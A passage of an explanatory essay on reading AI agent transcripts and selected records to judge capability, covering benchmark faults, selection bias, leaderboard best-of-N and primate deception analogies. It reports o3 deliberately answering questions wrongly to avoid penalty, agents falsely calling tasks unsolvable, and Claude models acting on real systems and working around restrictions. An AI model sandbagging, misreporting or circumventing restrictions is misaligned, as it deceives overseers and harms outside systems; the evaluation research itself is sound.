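The researchers also changed the rubric after looking at the results and then tested it on the same transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues advise testing on held-out cases, which were not used to write the rubric, because a rubric can fit the cases it was based on and do worse on others.

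Some agents had given up and claimed that the exercise was unsolvable or that the test environment was broken, and the new rubric counted this as avoiding the task. An agent may make such a claim to avoid an exercise it could do, or because it can't do the exercise. Anyone who sets aside all "refusals" before judging the agent's skill would therefore exclude some real failures and overestimate its ability.

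The last step is to relate the labels to the results. Kirgis and colleagues first count how often the behaviour occurs in successes and in failures. If agents cheat only in runs that they fail anyway, for example, cheating hasn't inflated the score. To measure how strongly a behaviour goes with success, a researcher can calculate a risk ratio:

risk ratio = success rate with the behaviour / success rate without it

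Agents might succeed in 30% of the runs in which they write their own tests and 15% of the others, but the tests may not cause the difference, since stronger models may write more of them. Controlling for the model and the task helps, but an experiment is better. Transluce ran one after using Docent to find that agents on InterCode, a benchmark that tests hacking among other skills, were calling software packages that weren't installed. Installing the packages raised GPT-4o's success rate from 68.6% to 78%.

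### Faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline

Kirgis and colleagues tried their method on τ-Bench Airline, a customer service test made by the company Sierra. An agent must follow the airline's written policy while it talks to a simulated customer, looks things up in a database and changes bookings. The researchers had results from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

The researchers began with tasks on which agents succeeded less than 5% of the time and tasks on which the more capable agents did relatively badly, and used these to develop a rubric. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read the transcripts in Docent, along with the instructions and the answer key, and judged whether the benchmark should have accepted the agent's work. Finally, the researchers checked each of the 50 tasks by hand and found faults in 25.

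| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key conflicts with the airline's policy | 9 | The key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids |
| The simulated customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The customer doesn't specify which booking to cancel |
| The database, a tool or the grading is wrong | 8 | The tool for upgrading a seat changes only the price |

The researchers measured success by pass^5, the chance that all five attempts at a task succeed. Across the 13 models, pass^5 averaged 20.8% on the full benchmark and 40.0% on the 25 tasks without faults. Kirgis and colleagues conclude that the benchmark had missed about half of the models' capability.

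#### What the doubled score shows

Dropping tasks that agents fail will raise the average whether or not the tasks are faulty. The published averages are enough to calculate how much of the rise came from this. The pass^5 scores add up to 10.4 across all 50 tasks (an average of 20.8%) and 10.0 across the 25 tasks that were kept (an average of 40.0%). The 25 faulty tasks therefore contributed only 0.4, an average of about 1.6%.

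Removing 25 tasks with scores that close to zero would nearly double the average whether the tasks were faulty or just very hard. The increase is therefore not evidence that they were faulty, and showing that they were requires examining the tasks themselves.

The way the researchers chose which tasks to examine is only partly reassuring. A success rate below 5% could mean that a task is faulty or that it is hard. Poor results from the more capable agents are stronger evidence of a fault, because those agents should do better on a task that is merely hard. But if the answer key breaks the airline's policy, an agent that follows the policy carefully will fail.

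Hiding the grade from the judges could have kept them from making excuses for failed runs, but it's unclear whether the grade was hidden. The main text says the judges didn't see the result, but according to the appendix, they received failed runs, and the first step in their rubric was to check that the run had failed. Even with the grade hidden, a judge with the answer key can usually see that the agent did something else.

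The rubric also allows only failed runs to count as evidence of a fault in a task, so a task that accepts wrong work would stay in the benchmark and make the 40.0% too high.

The manual check is much better evidence. The researchers rejected 12 of GPT-5's 35 flags and 9 of Sonnet's 33, and they found faults that one judge or the other had missed. The faults are specific enough for anyone to check, such as a date of birth in the answer key that doesn't match the database. After finishing, Kirgis and colleagues discovered that a team at Amazon AGI had already reviewed the same tasks by hand. In this comparison, Kirgis and colleagues' own manual review counts as the truth.

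| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Precision | Recall | Agreement with Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon AGI, by hand | 24 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 41 of 50 tasks |
| GPT-5 | 35 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 36 of 50 tasks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 0.73 | 0.96 | 40 of 50 tasks |

The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks and disagreed on nine. This is good agreement, since teams that each flagged about half of the tasks at random would agree on about 25. Kirgis and colleagues knew which tasks agents had failed, which may have influenced some of their closer decisions, such as whether an instruction was ambiguous.

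Most of the faults are probably real, which makes 20.8% a poor measure of how well these models can do the job. Their score on a repaired benchmark is less certain. Their average over the 50 tasks would be 20% if they failed all 25 repaired tasks, 70% if they passed them all, and 40% if they did as well on them as on the rest. The claim that the benchmark missed half of their capability depends on that last assumption. Repairing the tasks and rerunning the agents would test it.

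The transcripts also showed a difference in propensity that the pass^5 scores did not. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

### Other ways a score can hide an ability

Faulty grading has understated other models' abilities too. Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks that METR uses, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. In CORE-Bench, an agent tries to reproduce a published paper's results by rerunning its code. The benchmark accepted too narrow a range of numerical answers, which led to a 17% underestimate of Claude Opus 4.5's performance.

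Corrections like these are easier to interpret than the one to τ-Bench, because a repaired grader can rescore the same runs without dropping any tasks. They may still be one-sided, because people look for bugs when a score is surprisingly low but may miss bugs that raise scores.

Conflicting instructions can also cause failures. In one evaluation, the benchmark's instructions required agents to decline to answer in some cases, while the scaffold's encouraged them to return as much as possible. In several other evaluations, mistakes in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks. Some of those mistakes will be the agent's own, so a tool error in a log is a reason to check what went wrong, but it doesn't by itself show that the agent could have completed the task.

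#### Refusals and giving up

The AI Security Institute examined 6,390 attempts by nine models at 71 hacking exercises. One agent refused in 10% of its attempts. Another set off its provider's detector for policy violations in 30%, which reflects the provider's service as much as the model. An ordinary pass rate counts the refused and flagged attempts as failures.

If an agent refuses 10% of exercises and passes 45% of the total, it passes half of those it attempts. That would be a fair estimate of its skill if it refused at random, but the estimate is too high if it refuses mainly the hardest exercises, because the remaining ones are easier than average. A version of the model without the refusal training, run on the same exercises, would give a better estimate.

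Several agents often gave up on difficult exercises, and in about 30% of their messages they said something like "the task can't be solved with the information provided". If the exercise is solvable, this claim is false, and it may also understate the agent's ability. The transcript alone can't show whether it does, but AISI could learn more by telling the agent to continue and seeing whether it succeeds.

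Two other agents called a tool in fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required a call in every turn. This failure to follow the scaffold's rules is weak evidence of how much they know about hacking.

Transcripts occasionally include an explicit statement that the model is holding back. In tests by Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should get some wrong on purpose. Judging by the score alone, o3 would have seemed not to know the answers.

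#### Partial progress

A pass/fail score gives the same zero to an agent that completes nine steps out of ten and an agent that completes none. On SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming, agents that wrote tests for their own code tended to get further with the intermediate steps, but this didn't show up in the final results because hardly any agent solved a whole problem.

Someone assessing risk may care about partial progress, since a person could supply the missing step. Partial progress is weaker evidence that the agent could finish alone, because the last step may be the hardest.

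Sometimes an agent stops because it has used up its token budget. One analysis of cyberattack tests found that each tenfold increase in the number of tokens used improved performance by about the same amount, up to 50 million tokens. If a transcript breaks off at the limit while the agent is still making progress, the obvious test is to rerun the agent with a larger budget.

### Objections to log analysis

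Kirgis and colleagues argue that even careful benchmark designers can't foresee everything an agent will do, especially in long tasks. This is their reply to people who think the remedy for faulty benchmarks is better ones. The argument is convincing for shortcuts, which agents invent as they go, but less so for τ-Bench, where the answer key contradicted the written policy. A proofreader could have caught that mistake before any agent ran, although in practice the reviewers knew where to look because of the failed runs.

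Another view is that only results matter, so an agent that finds an unexpected way to succeed has still succeeded. Kirgis and colleagues answer that a benchmark is meant to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and an agent may not repeat a success that depends on a quirk of the test when the scaffold or setting changes. But in a cyberattack, an unexpected route into a real network is as bad as the expected one.

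A more practical worry is that the language models reading the transcripts may be no more trustworthy than the scores they are meant to check. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one kind of behaviour in a text is much easier than carrying out a task over thousands of steps. That is plausible, but a third of GPT-5's flags in their case study were wrong. An evaluator who relied on GPT-5 alone would have thrown out 35 of the 50 tasks, including 12 sound ones. The language models were useful for choosing what people should read, but people still had to decide which tasks to throw out.

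Reading long transcripts is also expensive, and the money could pay for more runs or more tasks. Kirgis and colleagues reply that a judge reads each transcript only a few times, while the agent had to process its growing context at every step. They also think an evaluator learns more from reading a few logs closely than from running the agent again. This will often be true when a score has a hidden flaw, because more runs would repeat the flaw. But more runs are a better use of the money when the evaluator wants to know how reliably an agent succeeds.

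Outsiders can use these methods only if they can see the logs. Companies have reasons to withhold them, such as privacy, trade secrets and the risk that test answers will end up in training data. Kirgis and colleagues suggest removing sensitive details and giving independent evaluators controlled access.

### Estimating what Claude does at Anthropic

Records of ordinary work show what people use a system for, which may be well short of what it can do. In a passage quoted on the website Ftrain, Anthropic compares METR's tests with turns in Claude Code, the stretches of work before the agent hands back to the user. METR had judged a model able to do tasks that would take a human nearly 5 hours, while only one turn in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is human working time and the second is how long the model ran. In ordinary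 use, Claude also stops to ask for feedback and users interrupt it, so short turns are weak evidence that it couldn't have worked for longer.

Usage records can still provide evidence that tests can't. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up its own development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside AI companies. Anthropic published some of that evidence in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which estimates the share of the company's research and development that AI performs.

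The estimate uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which divided the work of a frontier AI company into six categories and more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI rated each task from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", meaning it can complete most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, it works with no human involvement.

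Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic's own models produced the company's ratings from internal work records, including Slack messages. By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and no area that Anthropic measured had reached level 5.

These records are better evidence than Claude's general opinion of itself because they describe particular pieces of work, but they are less direct than transcripts. A Slack message may report what an employee thought Claude had done, or it may repeat Claude's own summary. If it repeats the summary, the rating partly depends on a self-report.

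#### Claude as the rater of Claude's work

Some models favour the output of models like themselves, so Claude might give Claude too much credit, which would make the 26% too high. This could easily happen because the line between "collaborates" and "leads" is a matter of judgement. If an engineer rejected two plans before Claude carried out the third, one rater might say the engineer led and another might say Claude did.

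The February figure limits how large this bias could be. If the same model used the same rubric for both months, it can't have often labelled ordinary work as led by AI, or the February figure would have been higher than 1%. A newer or more lenient rater in August could account for part of the rise. So could a small real change, if much of the work moved from just below level 4 to just above it.

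Anthropic could check the ratings the way Dubois and colleagues checked their refusal judge. People who had seen the work could label a random sample without knowing Claude's ratings, and a model from another company could rate the same records. If the other model gave similar figures, favouritism towards Claude would be unlikely to explain the ratings, though both models could still misread the records in the same way. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that no standard method exists and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work is a risk.

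Even if the 26% is accurate, it is the share of the work that Claude led rather than the share it is able to lead. Staff may keep a task because they enjoy it, because a mistake would be expensive or because they haven't tried handing it over. The other 74% therefore includes work that nobody has asked Claude to lead, as well as work that it can't lead. But some of the work counted as led by Claude may have succeeded only because a supervisor corrected it, in which case the 26% would overstate what Claude can lead.

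METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's work, drawing on access to internal data and staff. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the researchers concluded Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. That is broadly consistent with Claude doing more of the work, but it doesn't test the 26% figure, because a company can speed up for other reasons.

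Readers also can't check much of METR's reasoning. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify but defended them.

### Actions on real websites that nobody intended

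Operators can also learn from logs that a system has done something they believed was impossible. On 23 July 2026, Anthropic began to review transcripts of its cybersecurity tests and stopped all such tests the same day, after finding signs that Claude might have reached the internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the review covered more than 141,000 transcripts. The earliest incidents dated from April, so the evidence had been in the logs for about three months.

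A misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model had all acted on real systems that they had been told were simulated. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, which covers a much larger follow-up in September, quotes the company's explanation that Claude had been told it had no internet access.

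This is an unusually clear case of a record contradicting what a model would probably have reported about itself. If someone had asked one of these models whether it could reach a real website, its instructions would have led it to answer no. That answer would have been wrong about its access, not its skill. The incidents also provide evidence about skill, because some of the actions worked against systems that weren't built as exercises. They don't show how often such attempts would succeed, because they weren't planned as a test.

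In October 2026, Anthropic reported on a wider search of internal use as well as evaluations, which found more cases of unintended actions on real websites. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. This is evidence of a propensity as well as an ability, because Claude did something its operators had tried to prevent. In the July cases, by contrast, the models had been told that the targets were simulated.

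People can't read 481 million transcripts, so a search on that scale depends on automatic scanners. Even a very accurate scanner produces many false alarms when real incidents are rare. If it wrongly flagged one harmless transcript in a thousand, it would raise about 481,000 false alarms, and if it also caught 100 real incidents, only about one flag in 4,800 would be genuine. The flags therefore need further rounds of filtering before people review them. Mint reports that Anthropic's routine monitoring of agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for another automated review and passes about 50 to people.

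Reviewers can confirm an incident by reading its transcript, but ruling out missed incidents is much harder. If reviewers read 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts that the scanner had not flagged and found nothing, the 3/n rule would put the upper bound on the rate of missed incidents at 0.1%. Across 481 million transcripts, that would still allow for about 481,000 missed incidents.

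## How the selection of episodes distorts the record

Anthropic could at least search every transcript it had kept. But most people who argue about what AI systems can do see only the episodes that someone chose to publish, which may be few and unusual.

### Four filters

Before an episode can serve as evidence, people have to attempt the task, store the run and publish it, and an analyst has to find it. An agent might repair an old accounting program that several engineers had given up on, but only because a user thought the job was worth trying. The user would then probably keep the log and might post it, and other people would share it until it was easy to find. If the agent had failed, the user would probably have closed the window and told nobody.

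Even when a log survives, it may be fragmented. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the company can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product. When customers build their own agents on its models, it can't reliably tell which requests belong to the same session, so it sees a long piece of work as many separate steps. Some industries also keep better records than others of failures caught in time. According to *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026), aviation has a mature system for reporting them confidentially, while healthcare AI and content moderation have less standardised ones.

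People are more likely to publish dramatic episodes than ordinary ones. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) collected posts on the social network X about AI systems that seemed to pursue unintended goals in secret. To post such a transcript, someone has to notice the behaviour, understand why it matters, have an X account and be free to share their work, which many professional developers are not. The study concludes that the true rate is almost certainly higher than its data suggest, but that nobody can tell by how much without AI developers' internal monitoring data. The number of posts probably does understate the number of incidents, but incidents will be far more common among posted transcripts than among all conversations.

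Analysts miss some of what is public. Public databases of AI incidents draw mostly on news reports. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) warn that these databases overrepresent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and underrepresent slow or widespread harms.

Who keeps a collection affects whether it favours successes or failures. A company's showcase favours successes, while *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of things that have gone wrong with AI agents, favours failures because people seldom report a safeguard that worked. The registry's largest block of records comes from a single research site, and companies that are good at disclosing problems appear more often. The paper therefore warns against using any of its counts to estimate how common incidents are or how risky a company is.

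### The arithmetic of a selected record

Let p be the true success rate over all attempts, a the chance that a success reaches the record, and b the chance that a failure does. The share of successes in the record is then

s = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b)

Suppose a system succeeds in 2% of its attempts, and that 90% of the successes but only 1% of the failures are recorded. Out of 10,000 attempts, 200 succeed and 9,800 fail. The record contains 180 of the successes and 98 of the failures, so the recorded success rate is about 65%, although the true rate is 2%.

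Dividing the successes by the failures gives a simpler form:

s / (1 − s) = p / (1 − p) × a/b

The distortion therefore depends only on the ratio a/b, which is 90 in this example. Smaller biases in several filters can combine to produce a ratio this large. If a success is 4.5 times as likely as a failure to get through each of the last three filters (storage, publication and search), the combined ratio is 4.5³, or about 91.

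Anyone who knows the ratio can work back to the true rate:

p = s / (s + (1 − s) × a/b)

For a record in which 65% of the episodes are successes, the answer varies enormously.

| How many times likelier a success is to reach the record (a/b) | True success rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1 (failures are favoured) | 95% |
| 1 (no selection) | 65% |
| 10 | 16% |
| 90 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% |

Without some idea of the ratio, we can infer almost nothing about reliability from the 65%. If failures are never recorded, s is 100% whatever the true rate, and no formula can recover p.

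Changes over time are easier to interpret than absolute success rates. If the ratio of the chance that a success is recorded to the chance that a failure is recorded stays the same, it cancels out when an analyst compares two periods. For example, if the recorded share of successes rises from 65% to 79%, the odds of success in the record have roughly doubled. The true odds have then doubled too, even if the analyst knows neither true rate. Mengesha and colleagues prefer trends to absolute figures for much the same reason. But the ratio may change, because people may stop posting AI successes as they become ordinary, and the record could then show a decline while the system improved.

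If an agent repaired the accounting program, that success is real even if it was selected for publication and 9,800 failures were not. But those failures matter to anyone judging whether the agent would succeed again.

Selection makes it more important to check that each success is real, because selecting successes also selects failures that were mistaken for successes. Suppose an AI succeeds in 200 of 10,000 attempts, and a grader wrongly passes one failure in 200. That adds 49 false successes to the 200 real ones. If real and false successes are equally likely to be recorded, about 20% of the recorded successes are false, although the grader was wrong in only 0.5% of all attempts. If the true success rate were 0.1%, there would be 10 real successes and 50 false ones, so most of the recorded successes would be false.

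### Abilities that nobody tries

Records cover only tasks that somebody attempted, so they can miss an ability completely. Suppose a chatbot could turn scanned tables into spreadsheets 80% of the time but tells users that it can't. Of 10,000 people who need this, 9,900 believe it and type the figures in by hand, while 100 insist and 80 of them get what they wanted. An analyst who searches the logs finds 80 successes among millions of conversations and may conclude that the ability is marginal. If everyone had believed the chatbot, the analyst would have found none.

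The self-report's understatement has then carried over into the record. Their agreement doesn't confirm the self-report, because the self-report helped to produce the record. The logs may even look like strong evidence of inability. If the 9,900 people asked once and accepted the refusal, the logs would contain 9,920 failed requests and only 80 successes.

People can also keep their best examples out of a study. METR (2026) compared how long open-source developers took to complete tasks with and without AI. With AI, developers who had taken part in an earlier study needed an estimated 18% less time, and new recruits 4% less, though the uncertainty ranges for both groups included no change. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up, and that the effect could be much larger for the developers and tasks that stayed out of the experiment. Developers who depend on AI have a reason to avoid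 a study that may require them to work without it. Asking them how much time they save would not reliably measure the effect, because METR has found developers' estimates unreliable.

Ordinary use may also leave abilities untried. The longest 0.1% of Claude Code turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in early October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. This threshold rose steadily instead of jumping when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that existing models could already have worked independently for longer than users let them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". New users let Claude act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions of experience.

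The steady rise is suggestive, but the product was also improving and its users were changing. The comparison between new and experienced users has a selection problem. People who got poor results probably gave up long before their 750th session, so the experienced users may be those whose work suited Claude from the start. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they had not simply learned to leave it alone.

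### The best of many versions

A developer can run many versions of a model and report only the best result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, documented this on Chatbot Arena, a website where users type a request, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores. On the usual scale, a model should win about 64% of its contests against a model scoring 100 points lower, and about 51% against one scoring 10 points lower.

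Some companies could test unreleased versions of their models on the site without publishing the scores. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues counted 27 private versions from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. They found none from academic laboratories. Meta's total rose to 43 when they included the site's separate leaderboard for models that handle images.

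The highest of several measured scores is too high on average, because the version that achieved it was probably lucky as well as good. If N versions are equally good and their scores contain random error with standard deviation σ, the best score exceeds the true one by an average of about 1.5σ when N is 10, 2.0σ when N is 27 and 2.2σ when N is 50.

Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with uncertainty of roughly 20 points either way. That gap can only be luck, yet four other models ranked between the two copies. They also submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059 with nine models in between, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality. With uncertainty of roughly 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies would score about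 20 points too high on average.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It says that any developer may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that the site's policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. It also correctly notes that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margin of error, but this doesn't answer the objection, because a developer who picks the higher score benefits from this kind of error.

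LMArena's estimate of the size of the effect is more convincing than that of Singh and colleagues. They simulated private testing and found that it raised the best score by a large amount, but the result depended on how widely they assumed the versions would vary. Their paper also reports inconsistent gains, about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks towards zero as new votes come in.

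If a developer had tested more than 10 versions of a model at once, LMArena planned to label the released model's score "provisional" until it had received 2,000 new votes. New votes help because the model wasn't selected for doing well on them. But if the score pools old and new votes, adding 2,000 new votes to 2,000 old ones only halves the selection bias. Calculating the score from the new votes alone would remove it.

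LMArena also argues that a benchmark should help developers find their best model. If one of 27 versions is better, the public gets a better model and its high score is deserved. The programmer Simon Willison objects that the unpublished scores would have told people how well a company was doing at building models. New votes can correct the winner's score, but they won't show whether the other 26 versions were nearly as good or much worse. Singh and colleagues propose banning developers from withdrawing scores and limiting each to, for example, three private versions at a time. The paper discloses that several of them worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but others can easily repeat their experiment with identical copies.

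The site also collected much more evidence about some models than others. Models from Google and OpenAI took part in up to 34% of a day's contests, compared with at most 3.3% for models from the startup Reka. LMArena replies that it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience. A model that appears ten times as often has roughly ten times as many chances to do something remarkable, so the number of remarkable episodes is a poor way to compare models.

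### Records of deception in primates

Primatologists faced the same problem when they compared species. In the 1980s, many of them had seen a monkey or ape apparently trick a companion, but few had seen it often enough to publish. For *Tactical deception in primates*, Whiten and Byrne (1988) sent a questionnaire to 115 researchers and assembled 75 records of such incidents. They defined tactical deception as using a normal act in an unusual context, so that a familiar companion misreads it and the deceiver benefits. In one case, a baboon being chased suddenly stood and scanned the horizon, as baboons do when they spot a predator. The pursuer stopped to look and never resumed the chase, although the observers could see nothing there.

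Thomas replied in *Misdescription and misuse of anecdotes and mental state concepts* that such anecdotes are not acceptable data. An observer can never be sure of having seen everything relevant, and the baboon may have noticed something the observer missed or mistaken a rock for a predator. Descriptions also tend to include the observer's conclusion. An observer who writes that two chimpanzees were courting "surreptitiously" has decided that they were hiding something. Thomas argues that even "chased" is an interpretation, because the baboons might have been playing.

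This objection is about whether each success was genuine, so it would apply even if the researchers had recorded every minute of the animals' lives. An AI system's successes are often easier to verify, because anyone can rerun a program it repaired, whereas the researchers can't go back to check where the baboon was looking.

Whiten and Byrne accepted that no single observation could be conclusive and that their method tended to collect only positive cases. They suggested comparing each case with how often the act happens anyway. For example, one female baboon had groomed a male who was holding meat. If she normally spent one minute in a thousand grooming him in that way, they argued, the chance of a coincidence was one in a thousand. This calculation ignores how the cases were selected. If observers watch thousands of such opportunities, a one-in-a-thousand coincidence will probably occur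 at least once, and they will report it rather than the others.

Comparing species was harder still. Chimpanzees had produced nine of the thirteen types of deception and gorillas only two. The questionnaire had gone to twelve chimpanzee researchers and ten gorilla researchers, so the number of people asked could not explain the gap. But all the chimpanzee examples came from captive animals or animals that people fed, which observers had watched especially closely. Gorillas also live in small, stable families, where deception may rarely help them. Whiten and Byrne wondered, too, whether chimpanzees attract scientists who hope to find cleverness. Lemurs and their relatives had produced no examples, but only three people who studied them had replied, so Whiten and Byrne drew no conclusion about them.

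The usual correction is to compare the number of records with the amount of study each species has received. Byrne and Whiten (1992) made a correction of this kind in *Cognitive Evolution in Primates* and still found unusually high levels of deception in baboons and especially chimpanzees. In *Neocortex size predicts deception rate in primates* (2004), Byrne and Corp also allowed for observers' effort, and reported that species with a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, deceived more often. Their study covered 18 species, according to Zimmer's *Machiavellian Monkeys* (2004).

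That result did not hold up in a later analysis. *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* (McNally and Jackson, 2013) used 24 species and measured research effort by the number of scientific papers on each one. It also included how many ways a species cooperates, such as sharing food or caring for one another's young. More cooperative species had more recorded deception, while neocortex size no longer had a significant effect. Its estimated effect was very uncertain, so this doesn't show that brain size is irrelevant. McNally and Jackson warn that the records are almost all anecdotes and open to many biases.

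Correcting for how much researchers have studied each group of animals can also leave a ranking intact. Chimpanzees, bonobos, orangutans and capuchin monkeys account for 96% of recorded tool use in primates, and *Brains, innovations, tools and cultural transmission* reports that they remain far above the average primate after this correction.

For AI systems, the equivalent of research effort is the number of serious attempts at a task. Dividing a model's recorded successes by its total number of conversations would be as crude as counting scientific papers, since most conversations never involve the ability in question. The correction also assumes that observers are equally ready to notice and report a success in every model. They probably aren't if they expect more from a famous one.

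### Remedies and where they fail

The most direct remedy is to keep a complete log. In the example of 10,000 attempts, the log would show all 200 successes and the true success rate of 2%. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) describes how much a complete record can change the conclusions drawn from selected episodes. Early reports of apes using sign language relied on the animals' most impressive moments. When the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every interaction with Nim, a chimpanzee who never acquired grammar, the recordings showed trainers unknowingly prompting him to make the right signs. His longest "sentence" was 16 signs of begging for an orange. A list of Nim's best signs would have left out both the prompting and the repetition.

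Even a complete log contains only what somebody attempted, and privacy may prevent even the company that holds it from reading it. When Anthropic studied how customers use its models, its staff could not read the conversations, and it left out groups of similar actions that involved too few customers. This exclusion protects people's privacy but could also remove a rare and surprising success.

Random sampling reduces the work of checking a large log. A random sample of 500 of the 10,000 attempts would usually give a success rate within about 1.2 percentage points of the true 2%. But sampling works badly for very rare events. If one session in a million shows an ability, a random sample of 500,000 sessions has only a 39% chance of including such a session. The unit of sampling also matters. Anthropic drew part of its sample from individual tool calls, so a project with 100 calls was 100 times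 as likely to appear as a project with one. This method suits the study of typical actions but distorts the picture of the typical project.

Fixing a list of tasks in advance is the only remedy here that can reveal abilities nobody has tried. The researcher gives the system every task, including those it says it can't do, and reports every result. But the list can include only tasks that somebody thought of. *The Agent Incident Registry* compared its real incidents with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases that use hidden instructions to try to hijack an agent. The test cases fell into only three of the registry's twelve categories. Selection can also happen before the list is final, as in METR's experiment, where some developers and tasks never entered the study.

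When the record already exists, an analyst can weight each episode by one divided by its chance of being in the record. In the example, each of the 180 recorded successes stands for 1/0.9 attempts and each of the 98 recorded failures for 100, which recovers the original 200 successes and 9,800 failures. Someone with access to complete logs could estimate these chances by randomly sampling successes and failures and checking how many had become public. The result is sensitive to errors in small chances. If the analyst thought 2% of failures reached the record instead of 1%, the estimated success rate would be 3.9%, nearly double the true rate. Weighting also cannot recover episodes with no chance of reaching the record, such as those in which people believed the chatbot and never asked, because their weight would be one divided by zero.

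An analyst who doesn't know these chances can still calculate bounds, using a method that the economist Charles Manski developed:

lowest possible rate = recorded successes / all attempts

highest possible rate = (recorded successes + unrecorded attempts) / all attempts

In the example, the bounds are 1.8% and 99%. The gap between them always equals the share of attempts that went unrecorded, so narrowing it to 10 percentage points would require recording 90% of attempts. Assuming that successes are at least as likely to be recorded as failures lowers the upper bound to 65%, but that assumption needs justification. Calculating the bounds also requires the total number of attempts, which a developer could publish without releasing any transcripts. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* proposes similar bounds for incident databases.

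Sometimes the data can't support an estimate of the true success rate. Mengesha and colleagues decline to give an estimate when the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom. Suppose an analyst knew only that the chance of being recorded was between 1 and 1,000 times as high for a success as for a failure. If 65% of recorded episodes were successes, the true rate could be anywhere from 0.2% to 65%. The top of that range is about 350 times the bottom, so by the same standard the analyst should not give a rate.

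Lower bounds also need checking. Mengesha and colleagues treat the harm in public databases as a hard minimum. One of their searches covered cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it, and 12 entries from 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. A few of the entries described whole groups of users, and a language model had estimated how many cases each entry covered, so the minimum is only as reliable as those estimates.

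## AI and the Erdős problems, a test of selected records

People have judged AI's ability to do research mathematics both from announced successes and from complete lists of attempts. Much of both kinds of evidence concerns the Erdős problems, which makes the two easier to compare.

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems and often offered cash prizes for solutions. In 2023, the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. By August 2026, the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

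An Erdős problem labelled "open" may already have been solved. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) quotes a description of the label as meaning, roughly, that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and didn't find one. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had identified ten "open" problems whose solutions were already in print.

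### Tao's register of AI contributions

The mathematician Terence Tao started a public wiki that tracks AI's contributions to the Erdős problems. Scientific American, citing the wiki, reports that AI tools helped move about 100 problems into the "solved" column in the months after October 2025. The tools mostly helped by finding old solutions, so the total is a poor measure of how many proofs AI had produced.

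In his caveats to the list, Tao warns that the problems differ in difficulty by "several orders of magnitude" and that many of the easier ones have never been seriously studied, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdos problem*.

The register's early history shows why he was cautious. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted a proof of Problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from an AI model. Barreto believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had answered the question in a 1977 paper. By 4 January, the pair had a solution to Problem 728, and nobody could find an earlier one. Even so, Barreto, who is one of Feng's co-authors, stresses that the argument closely follows earlier human work.

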